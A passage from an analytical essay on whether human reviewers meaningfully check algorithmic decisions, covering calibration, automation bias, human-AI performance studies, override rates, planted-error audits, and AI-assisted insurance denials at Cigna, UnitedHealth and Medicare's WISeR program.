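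He tentatively proposes a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision*, meaning, at a minimum, a decision by a system that does not rely on flawed training data and that meets the usual industry standards. Statisticians use "well calibrated" more narrowly, for a program whose probabilities match what actually happens. Suppose a program gives each of 1,000 benefit claimants a 90 percent probability of owing the agency money. It is well calibrated for this group if about 900 of them do, and overconfident if only 600 do.

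A program can be calibrated in this sense and still be useless. If 20 percent of all claimants owe money, a program that gives everyone a 20 percent chance of owing money is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish the claimants who owe money from those who don't. A right to a good machine decision therefore has to cover accuracy as well.

Huq argues against individual review mainly because it may increase the total number of errors. In 2005 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them. He thinks limiting appeals to people who lost would not solve the problem, because people with weak cases would appeal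 too, and wealth and education would partly determine who did.

He adds that many legal rules make only a fixed list of facts relevant, so nothing else a claimant says can change the result. These rules exclude new kinds of fact, such as her good character, but she can still correct a fact already on the list. If a benefit depends on fortnightly income, her payslips matter however rigid the rule is. The studies of probation officers are similarly limited, because the officers were predicting future crimes rather than checking whether a record was correct.

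### When the machine writes the analysis

A right to a well-calibrated decision is of little use if nobody can calibrate the output. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper on policing that has not yet been peer reviewed, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that this is true of *general-purpose AI*, which is software built on large language models that attempts almost any task a user can describe in words. They contrast it with *narrow AI*, which does one defined job, such as estimating the risk that someone will reoffend. Researchers can compare a risk score with what happened later, but they have no comparable test for a summary of witness statements, which can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true.

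Software that summarizes and assesses the evidence also changes the reviewer's job. An officer with a risk score adds what she knows about the case and decides whether the score makes sense. An officer who is given an assessment of the evidence hasn't done the analysis she needs to check it. To find a mistake, she must already know the correct analysis or work it out from the original statements, in which case the software has saved her little time. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force cannot have both the full savings and careful oversight.

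This argument is too strong for some mistakes. If a summary reports that a witness saw a red car and cites the page, the officer can check the claim in seconds. The argument is more convincing for omissions, such as a sentence in a doctor's letter that the summary leaves out, because the officer can find them only by reading everything.

Relins and Birks are more optimistic than Green about human oversight of narrow tools, but only because they assume that the officer has information the model lacks. A reviewer who can use only the model's data does not have that advantage.

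Relins and Birks's paper also suggests that shifting safeguards from the reviewer to the system would not be easy. If there is no accepted way to test general-purpose AI for a particular police task, an agency that stops relying on its reviewers has nothing to replace them with. Relins and Birks therefore recommend using narrow tools wherever practicable and pausing operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until an independent regulator decides there is enough evidence to end the pause.

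### Right about thousands, wrong about one

The most serious problem for Huq's proposal is that even a system that passes every test can be wrong about a particular person. Of the 1,000 claimants with a 90 percent probability of owing money, 100 owe nothing. If the agency demands repayment from all 1,000, it makes 100 false demands, even though the program is perfectly calibrated. The agency can learn from testing that about 100 such people exist, but not who they are. More data might reduce the program's mistakes, but someone would still need evidence about each person, such as her payslips, to find the people it is wrong about.

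Huq illustrates a version of this problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers that the screen is blue, while a friend walking past sees that it is. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue. Huq accepts that evidence like the friend's matters when the state assigns responsibility for past conduct in order to deter people, since penalties cannot deter if the evidence looks the same whatever a person does. But he thinks this does little to support a general right to a human decision, because governments mostly use machine learning for predictions, software can use individual evidence too, and the interest in deterrence belongs to the state.

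His answer works better for bail than for benefit debts, because whether a claimant was overpaid last year is a question about the past. An average of 1,000 a fortnight resembles the owner's guess because, unlike her payslips, it would be the same whichever fortnights the claimant had worked. The claimant also has an interest in not paying money she does not owe, whatever the effect on deterrence.

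A defender of Huq can reply that individual review would correct few of the 100 false demands. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of the 100 people who owe nothing complain, as do 90 of the 900 who owe money. A reviewer with no further evidence believes half of each group and cancels 10 false debts and 45 real ones, which raises the number of errors from 100 to 135. A reviewer who can obtain payslips might cancel 18 false debts and 5 real ones, which reduces the errors to 87. These totals count both kinds of error equally, although a false debt may hurt a poor family far more than an uncollected real debt hurts the agency. Huq's warning that review adds errors is therefore most persuasive when reviewers cannot find facts. But even the reviewer with payslips does not help the 80 people who owe nothing and never complained.

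Individual review can also hide a shared fault. If all 18 successful claimants had seasonal jobs, 18 different reviewers might each cancel one debt without noticing the pattern, and the agency could cite the cancellations as proof that its safeguards work. Citron points out that one repair to a program helps every later claimant. Huq argues that correcting cases one at a time can even delay such a repair, but he concedes that individual reviews may help diagnose problems in a system. That requires reviewers to record why they cancelled each debt, and someone to look for other people in the same situation.

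### Terms for a combination

Green would accept human reviewers if the agency has shown that they are effective. Huq accepts audits and some review of decisions after they are made, but not as an individual right. Supporters of hearings could accept everything Green asks of an agency, as long as a person who disputes a fact can still present her evidence to someone with the power to act on it.

For benefit debts, these positions are compatible. The agency would compare its averages with payslips before adopting the software. A claimant who disputed her debt would get a reviewer who could obtain her payslips. If the reviewer found that irregular work had made the average false, the agency would suspend similar debts and check them without waiting for complaints. Supporters of hearings would have a weaker case if the agency were only predicting whether someone will find work within a year,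 because no document could yet show whether the prediction was right. That person should still be able to correct the data behind the prediction.

Huq and Pasquale would disagree again if an agency could show that its reviewers, even with access to payslips, introduced as many errors as they removed. On Huq's reasoning, the agency should end the reviews and spend the money on better software. Pasquale would keep them, because he thinks a person is owed a chance to answer the case against her even when her answer does not make the system more accurate.

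## Do reviewers catch errors when they see only what the machine saw?

Many experiments have tested how well people make decisions with a machine's advice. Most compare their decisions with those of people who had no advice, or with the machine's own. Neither comparison directly shows whether a reviewer needs to find facts, but the experiments are more useful if we consider what the reviewer in each one knew that the machine did not.

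### Automation bias and missing evidence

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. For example, a caseworker might confirm a debt even though the payslips on her desk contradict it. In an *error of omission*, a person overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that in both cases, the person has access to information that would show the software is wrong.

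A reviewer who has only an annual income and a formula lacks that information. If he confirms a debt based on average earnings, he is wrong because he lacks the facts, not because of automation bias. A warning about automation bias may make him more willing to reject the software's outputs, but he still can't tell which ones to reject.

Training may help reviewers catch errors when contrary evidence is available. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people from the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public. The two groups probably differ in more than their training, so the result is only suggestive.

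*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on software agents, describes *anchoring bias*, which makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Other people disregard a program's good advice after seeing it err, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. To measure both mistakes, an experiment has to count the correct outputs people reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

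### How people and software perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the main summary of the older experiments. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and software did separately and together. To put different measures on one scale, the paper uses Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results.

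People with software did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the software (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as a reviewer must when confirming or cancelling a debt. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the software's output, as in most human review.

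These averages combine two opposite results. Where people were better than the software, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but where the software was better, adding a person made the results worse than leaving the software alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, both with the same screen layout, participant pool and software accuracy.

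| Task | Software alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In both tasks, participants saw the item that the software had classified, along with its prediction, and had no outside evidence about it. The bird result is therefore evidence that a reviewer can add something even with only the machine's data, since people could see things in a picture that the software had misread. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, competence helps reviewers only when they read the file better than the software does.

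The researchers also tested whether it helped to show people an explanation of the software's output or its confidence in that output. Neither made a significant difference to whether people and software together did better than the better of the two alone. The researchers did not report testing the effect of giving people evidence that the software lacked, so their averages don't show what seeing a payslip would add.

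Newer software has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover generative AI, which writes text or makes images, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The combination tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers caution that this part of their analysis does not establish cause and effect. An example of such a task would be a review in which a person gathers evidence and the software does the arithmetic.

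The researchers also used AI agents to find papers for the literature review and extract the numbers, and checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The review included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments must have used models that developers have since replaced.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticize people who advertise a "human in the loop" to make a system look safe without showing what the human achieves. They infer from the 2024 results that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but the results do not establish this. A better model can make the reviewer and model together more accurate than before, even if they fall further behind the model alone. But better models do make the reviewer's job harder, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs that the reviewer could wrongly change.

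### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose again that software flags 1,000 claimants as owing money and 100 of them owe nothing, but a reviewer now checks every flag instead of waiting for complaints. He has no outside evidence and overturns 5 percent of the flags at random. He will correct about 5 of the 100 wrong flags but also overturn about 45 of the 900 correct ones, raising the total number of errors from 100 to about 140.

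A second reviewer can obtain payslips. She catches 80 of the 100 wrong flags and mistakenly overturns 9 correct ones, which leaves 29 errors (the 20 she missed and the 9 she introduced). Her *override rate*, the share of outputs she changes, is 8.9 percent (89 of 1,000). If the first reviewer had overturned 89 outputs at random, he would have left about 171 errors.

| Reviewer | Flags overturned | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
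|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| No outside evidence, 5% at random | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| No outside evidence, 8.9% at random | 89 | about 9 | about 80 | about 171 |
| With payslips | 89 | 80 | 9 | 29 |

If an agency published only its override rate, the last two reviewers would look identical. A high rate is also not necessarily better than a low one. The reviewer who overturned 50 flags at random would have done more damage by overturning 89, and none by approving everything. Real reviewers rarely choose at random, because most files contain some clue, but when the clue is weak, their choices can be close to random.

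The condition for a review to reduce errors is simple. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

With *e* at 10 percent, *c* must be more than 9 times *f* for review to reduce errors. The reviewer with payslips easily meets this threshold, since she corrects 80 percent of the wrong flags and overturns 1 percent of the correct ones. If the software improves until only 1 percent of flags are wrong, *c* must be more than 99 times *f*, and she no longer meets it. Out of 1,000 flags, she would correct 8 errors and add about 10. Having a person look at the evidence therefore doesn't always reduce the number of errors, though the agency might still want to keep her because false debts do more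 harm than uncollected ones.

### Reviewers with evidence of their own

People do not always use the evidence they have, and may use it unevenly. In two experiments about decisions in the public sector, participants received a prediction of teachers' performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence in front of them. Neither experiment found automation bias. The second also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants tended to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

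These participants had information that a reviewer who sees only the output lacks, yet some teachers would still have received a worse review than others. This is another weakness of a single override rate, which can seem acceptable even when most overrides go to people the reviewers already favour. Green's proposal to check overrides for racial disparities would help detect this.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers hear allegations of child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that uses government records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk that a child would end up in care was high enough, the screen displayed a label saying that investigation was mandatory. A worker needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

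The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the program had calculated certain scores from incorrect inputs. The errors were often small, but they created an experiment that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. The researchers recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores they did see.

Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the hotline workers sent almost 60 percent for investigation when the correct score was higher, and around 30 percent of the others. If they had followed the screen blindly, they would have treated calls with the same displayed score alike. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. The hotline workers apparently recognized serious cases that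 the displayed score understated.

They did less well with scores that were too high. They overrode 43 percent of mistaken mandatory labels by not sending the call for investigation, compared with 34 percent of all mandatory labels. The difference is in the right direction, but 57 percent of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation. Some of those investigations may have been justified anyway, because risk as the program measures it is only one reason to visit a family.

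Besides seeing the score, the workers knew what the caller had said and could open the county's own records, which still showed a family's correct history when the program had read a zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access a key reason for the result. They also note that the workers had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. People hired later might be less able to read the records. Mitchell and colleagues review research that gives some reason for this concern, since people who rely on automation for a long time can lose the skills they need to check it.

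The researchers could not compare these workers with others who had no access to the records, so they could not separate the effect of the evidence from the effects of training or experience. Few of the workers may have realized that a score was wrong. They may have judged the case from the call and the records and given the score little weight. The outcome for the child is the same either way, but this possibility suggests that a reviewer can correct a machine's error without detecting a fault in the machine, if she has enough evidence to decide for herself.

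### What a reviewer can find in the file

Reviewers can catch some errors without new evidence. If an agency paid a woman 6,000 in benefits over a year and its software calculates that she must repay 9,000 for the same year, a reviewer can see from the file that the result is absurd. A reviewer can also see when a program has applied this year's income limit to last year's claim.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this kind of review. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued when the other side does not respond. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt collection cases, so the court's staff must check from the papers whether a company that bought an old debt has met the legal requirements for collecting it.

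The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly divided them into two groups. Each student reviewed 12 real cases, with at most 10 minutes for each, and decided whether the court papers satisfied seven requirements. One group worked unaided. The other also saw recommendations from a program that used the language model GPT-4.1 and linked each recommendation to passages in the papers. Three trained assistants also assessed every case, and the researchers treated their majority view as the right answer.

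On the average requirement, students who used the program were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided students and nearly 13 seconds faster. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a case that unaided students had judged correctly, but they caught most of the program's mistakes. Both the students and the program had only the papers, about 55 pages per case. Reviewers who see only the machine's file can therefore correct the machine when the file contains the answer and they can check it quickly.

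The requirements were well suited to a review of the papers alone. One was that the company had sued within four years of the last payment and had sworn evidence of the payment date. A student could find the two dates and compare them, but could not find out whether the payment date was true or whether the company was suing the right person. However, the law requires the company to support its claim, so a gap in the papers was itself a reason to refuse judgment, as it would be for a benefit debt that an agency has to prove.

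The results for this requirement also show that a higher rejection rate doesn't mean reviewers catch more errors. Each group did 204 reviews, and in 32 of them the claim failed the requirement. The published rates imply that the unaided students rejected about 71 claims, including 29 of the 32 they should have rejected. The students with the program rejected only about 54, including 31 of the 32. Their total was lower because they rejected about 23 valid claims, compared with about 42 for the unaided students.

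Some of the other findings depend on very few cases. The students with the program correctly rejected 82 percent of the cases with the most serious defects, compared with 73 percent for the unaided students, but there were only 11 such cases, so the two groups differed by one case. The study also used GPT-4.1, which was no longer a leading model when the study appeared in July 2026. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but people might find the remaining ones harder to notice.

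Court staff had done considerably worse than the students. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none for failing these requirements, although 6 had defects that should have prevented judgment. The court had the authority to refuse requests, and its staff knew the law and had the same papers as the students. But staff had about four minutes per case, whereas the students had up to ten and worked from a checklist. Worledge and colleagues did not test which of these differences mattered, but the comparison suggests that authority and competence may not be enough under a heavy workload.

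A better display does not always make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents on multi-step tasks. Participants who read a detailed log of the steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed a screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An agency that relies on its reviewers' opinions of a new screen could therefore easily overestimate how much it improves their accuracy.

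### Testing a review with planted errors

To measure *c* and *f*, an agency needs cases in which it already knows the right answer. It could plant errors among ordinary outputs, along with outputs it had verified as correct, without telling reviewers which were which. It would then count how many of the errors reviewers corrected and how many of the correct outputs they wrongly overturned. Afterwards, it would have to remove the planted cases so that they did not affect anyone's benefits. If reviewers caught 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between about 72 and 88 percent.

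*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a careful version of this test, although its reviewers are AI models, so it provides no direct evidence about people. Each reviewer receives a draft summary of company accounts that contains either no error or one planted wrong figure, such as a figure from another period or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer can look up lines in the original accounts, and the system counts the look-ups. An agency could similarly record whether a caseworker opened the payslips before confirming a debt. A caseworker who never opens them is rubber-stamping, even if most of the debts are real.

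The quality of this kind of test depends on the choice of errors. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on software security, proposes a ratio that helps reveal a bad choice. It is the share of the system's own errors that a checker misses, divided by the share of independently planted errors the checker misses. A ratio of 1 means the checker is no worse at finding the system's errors than at finding others. A ratio well above 1 means the checker tends to fail where the system fails.

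The ratio would show why the file matters in income averaging. To use invented numbers, suppose a reviewer with only annual totals and the formula misses 10 of 100 planted arithmetic mistakes, but 90 of 100 debts that are false because the claimant's earnings were irregular. His ratio is 90 ÷ 10 = 9. A reviewer with payslips might miss 10 of the arithmetic mistakes and 20 of the false debts, for a ratio of 2. An agency that planted only arithmetic mistakes would find that both reviewers caught 90 percent of them, and might conclude that payslips were unnecessary.

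To calculate the ratio, someone must compare a sample of the software's real outputs with primary evidence to find out which are wrong. The sample should include cases that the software did not flag. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. Even an excellent reviewer of fraud flags cannot help someone whose benefit the software has set too low.

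### Recording a judgment before showing the output

An agency can also ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the software's, then show them the software's decision and note whether they change their minds. This shows how much they rely on the software and in which cases. Ghanem notes that someone who reads the software's decision before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

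*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) suggests how large the effect can be in a low-stakes setting, the review of AI-made video advertisements. Software flagged possible faults in how the advertisements depicted the product, and human reviewers accepted 75 percent of these findings. But when the researchers checked the software against labels that people had assigned without seeing its findings, only 46 percent of the findings were correct. One reviewer had marked far fewer scenes as faulty than a colleague when both worked without the software. With the software's findings on the screen, the same reviewer marked 59 percent of scenes, close to the other reviewers' 64 percent. The software had probably produced this agreement, but a manager might have taken it as a sign of quality.

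The study was small, with five reviewers in the main round and two in the round without the software. The software may have drawn attention to real faults that people missed on their own, in which case the true share of correct findings was higher than 46 percent. A blind judgment shows an agency what a reviewer would have decided independently, but that decision may be wrong.

Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the software's can also reveal missing evidence when they cannot find facts themselves. For example, a reviewer checking an averaged debt could be asked how much the woman earned in each fortnight. If he has only her annual total of 26,000, he should say that he cannot tell. Once the screen displays 1,000 a fortnight, he has a figure to approve and is much more likely to miss the gap in the evidence. If reviewers often reply that the file does not contain the answer,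 the agency learns that it needs better evidence, however often they override the software.

Automation saves an agency little work if a reviewer decides every case from the beginning, so most agencies could review only a sample this way.

### Comparing overrides with known errors

An override rate is informative when the agency also knows how often the software is wrong, because reviewers cannot correct more outputs than they change. If 10 percent of flags are wrong and reviewers overturn 1 percent of all flags, they have corrected at most a tenth of the errors, even if every override was right. The Los Angeles court rejected none of the 92 requests, so it stopped none of the at least 6 that were seriously defective.

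Comparing a reviewer's overturn rate with the error rate can expose a bad review, but matching rates don't show that the review was good. A reviewer who overturns 10 percent of flags when 10 percent are wrong may have found every error, or may have chosen flags at random and missed about 90 percent of the errors. To tell which happened, the agency has to look at which flags the reviewer overturned.

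None of these methods by itself shows whether access to evidence improves review. To test this, an agency could randomly assign reviewers to two groups and give both the same flagged cases, with equal training and time. One group would work only from the file, while the other could also obtain payslips and telephone claimants. The agency would need to verify the correct answer in every case independently, and to include both decisions that misapplied a rule and decisions based on false facts. If the groups did equally well on misapplied rules but only the second found the false facts, the agency could limit telephone calls to cases that depend on a disputed fact. If the second group did no better on either kind of error, the agency would have good reason to spend the money on repairing the software instead.

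## Doctors who review insurance denials

When an American health insurer proposes to refuse care as medically unnecessary, a physician usually has to approve the refusal, and she can reverse it. She also knows far more about medicine than a typical loan officer knows about credit scores. But this authority and competence may not be enough for meaningful oversight, because she may decide without opening the patient's medical record.

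### From a request to a signature

An insurer can review care before treatment (*prior authorization*), during a stay in a facility, or when the bill arrives. The process is broadly similar each time. Software compares the request with the insurer's coverage rules and approves those that clearly fit. A nurse or another clinician reviews the rest. If they cannot approve a request, a physician decides, and the patient gets a letter.

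UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the later steps at naviHealth, a subsidiary that manages care after patients leave hospital. Its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, deal directly with patients, families and nursing homes. They may approve coverage but not deny it. A coordinator who cannot tell whether care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians with eight to twelve weeks of training for the job. The company says they review each patient's clinical information individually.

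The people involved in a denial differ in how well they can find facts. A coordinator can ask a nursing home whether the patient managed the stairs that morning, but a medical director who works from the coordinator's notes depends on what the coordinator thought to ask and write down.

Software that compares billing codes has less information. Cigna's coverage policy, as patients quote it in a lawsuit against the company, treats a certain ultrasound scan as necessary for a woman at increased risk of ovarian cancer. Suppose a patient's mother and sister both had ovarian cancer, but only her medical record mentions it. Her clinic bills for the scan with the diagnosis code for a routine visit, so the software finds no match and flags the bill. A gynaecologist who saw only the two codes would confirm that they did not match and wrongly refuse to pay.

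### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is a Cigna process for reviewing payment requests. The patients suing Cigna allege that PxDx compares treatments with preset criteria and lets doctors reject requests that do not match, in batches of hundreds or thousands, without opening a file. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". According to Hilton, in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company has also said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

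The best-known allegation is that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* traces the figure to the news organization ProPublica, which cited documents. Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory". So far, the court has repeated the figure only as an allegation.

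The arithmetic is at least plausible. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, which a few doctors could easily spend in two months. But 1.2 seconds is an average, so it does not show that a doctor looked at every claim. A doctor who spent 20 minutes on a batch of 1,000 and then signed it would produce the same average, whether she checked a few claims carefully or glanced down a list. Nobody could read 300,000 medical records in 100 hours, so if the figure is right, the doctors had almost no medical information to apply their training to.

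In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. At that stage he generally had to assume the patients' allegations were true. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and the company argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the process. The judge rejected this reading in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), holding that a plan with this wording does not let an algorithm decide, even if a medical director "pushes the button".

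The judge interpreted Cigna's promise but did not find that Cigna had broken it. He sided with Cigna on the main factual question he considered, which was whether three of the six patients' insurance claims had gone through PxDx. Cigna's evidence was that it sends a separate letter after every PxDx denial and had sent none to these three patients. They offered no evidence in reply, so he found that their claims had not gone through PxDx. One of them was the woman whose suit quoted the ultrasound policy. He also dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits, because no patient had identified the plan terms that covered the treatment.

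Two named patients remain in the case. In August, lawyers for both sides told the court in a *Joint Stipulation* (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026) that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the patients file their argument for a class action by 29 October 2026. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A second class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

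### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Gene Lokken of Wisconsin had a *Medicare Advantage* plan, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people who are 65 or older or disabled. In May 2022 he went into the hospital with a fractured leg and ankle. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that he had physical therapy that July, that appeals followed a denial of coverage, and that his plan did not pay for his care afterwards.

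The parties dispute who decided this. Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict, instead of physicians, to deny care. UnitedHealth says the program helps patients and care teams plan for future needs, and that physicians make every decision to deny coverage as medically unnecessary.

Federal law blocked several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but two contract claims survive, which concern UnitedHealth's statement in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians, and how the company evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations. UnitedHealth does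 not have to disclose the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the program. The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions at all.

The same order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase warrants scrutiny, but it does not show how many denials were wrong. It also does not show that nH Predict caused them, since naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived with the software.

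Even a verdict might not settle whether the physicians' review was valuable. If UnitedHealth proves that physicians decided every case, it may have kept its promise about who would decide, but we still would not know whether the physicians read the therapists' notes or relied on the prediction and a summary.

In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In September 2026, UnitedHealth was still denying nearly all the allegations, and the court had not certified a class.

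### Medicare's WISeR model

Original Medicare, which the government runs itself, seldom used prior authorization before January 2026, when it began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial started with 13 services, including spinal steroid injections, skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. In each state, a private contractor uses AI to help review prior authorization requests. A doctor may treat the patient without asking first, but the contractor then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, requires a qualified clinician to review every denial.

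The government has some reason to check these services. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* cites an inspector general's warning that Medicare spending on skin substitutes rose nearly 700 percent in two years, raising concerns about fraud. However, KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* attributes most of that growth to higher prices, which a clinician cannot lower by deciding whether a patient needs the product.

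The main worry about independence is that contractors receive a share of the savings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the program and sued for its records, explains that contractors earn money from requests they deny, unless the patient wins on appeal. CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* confirms that contractors can also earn money when a review before payment ends in a denial. CMS believes contractors will try to get each decision right the first time. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the agency will monitor denials and can cut a contractor's pay or remove it from the program.

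According to EFF, however, poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. Suppose a contractor receives 10 percent of what its denials save Medicare. A denial that saves $1,000 earns it $100 with a good score and at least $90 with a bad one, while an approval earns it nothing. The contractor still profits from one more wrong denial unless that denial would lower its score or make the contractor more likely to be removed. A clinician at such a company may have full authority to approve a request, but her employer forgoes the payment when she does.

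The records EFF obtained show that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS later ordered Virtix to submit an improvement plan, but for missing deadlines. Contractors are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. In Ohio, the contractor warned CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. An early approval in Ohio therefore doesn't show that anyone reviewed the request.

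The best evidence on the program's effects is a study by Neprash and Barnett, which compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent relative to their earlier level, and the other services fell by 19.5 percent. The researchers could not tell whether the care that was not provided was wasteful or necessary. The decline may also include patients whose doctors never sent a request, so it does not measure how well clinicians judged the requests they saw.

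None of these figures shows what the clinicians read or how often they disagreed with the software. Doctors have one way to give a reviewer new facts, a telephone conversation known as a *peer-to-peer* review, in which the treating doctor speaks for the patient. But *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that physicians in Arizona spent over an hour on the phone trying to arrange one, then waited weeks for it.

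Gathering evidence also burdens patients. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher, drives two and a half hours each way for the injections that treat his back pain. CBS News reports that after WISeR began, he made one trip only to learn that he needed approval, and another for the injection. His clinic then wanted him to return to fill in a form about how he felt, which it had never asked him to do before, and he did not go. The clinic might have been able to collect the same information by telephone.

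### What successful appeals reveal

In 2023, patients and doctors appealed 11.7 percent of Medicare Advantage plans' prior authorization denials, according to figures insurers reported to Medicare. The insurers wholly or partly overturned 81.7 percent of the appealed denials.

Of every 1,000 denials, only 117 were appealed, and insurers overturned about 96 of those, or about four in five. That rate may not hold for all denials, because nobody looked again at the other 883. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the error rate for all denials could be anywhere from about 10 percent, if the other 883 were all correct, to about 98 percent, if they were all wrong.

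As with the disability claimants who appealed in *Mathews*, the 117 are also unlikely to be typical, and some reversals may rest on records that the first reviewer never saw. That would be little comfort to the patient, because a competent physician would have refused care over a missing document.

Politicians and lawyers often leave out how few people appeal. Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* describes a letter that cites a 2018 inspector general's report for the claim that 75 percent of denied requests were overturned on appeal. The inspector general had found that people appealed about 1 percent of denials, and that insurers overturned 75 percent of those. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* reports that plaintiffs suing a large Medicare Advantage insurer allege that more than 90 percent of its denials were overturned on appeal.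 Even if that is true, it is weak evidence about the denials nobody appealed.

### What two states require the doctor to examine

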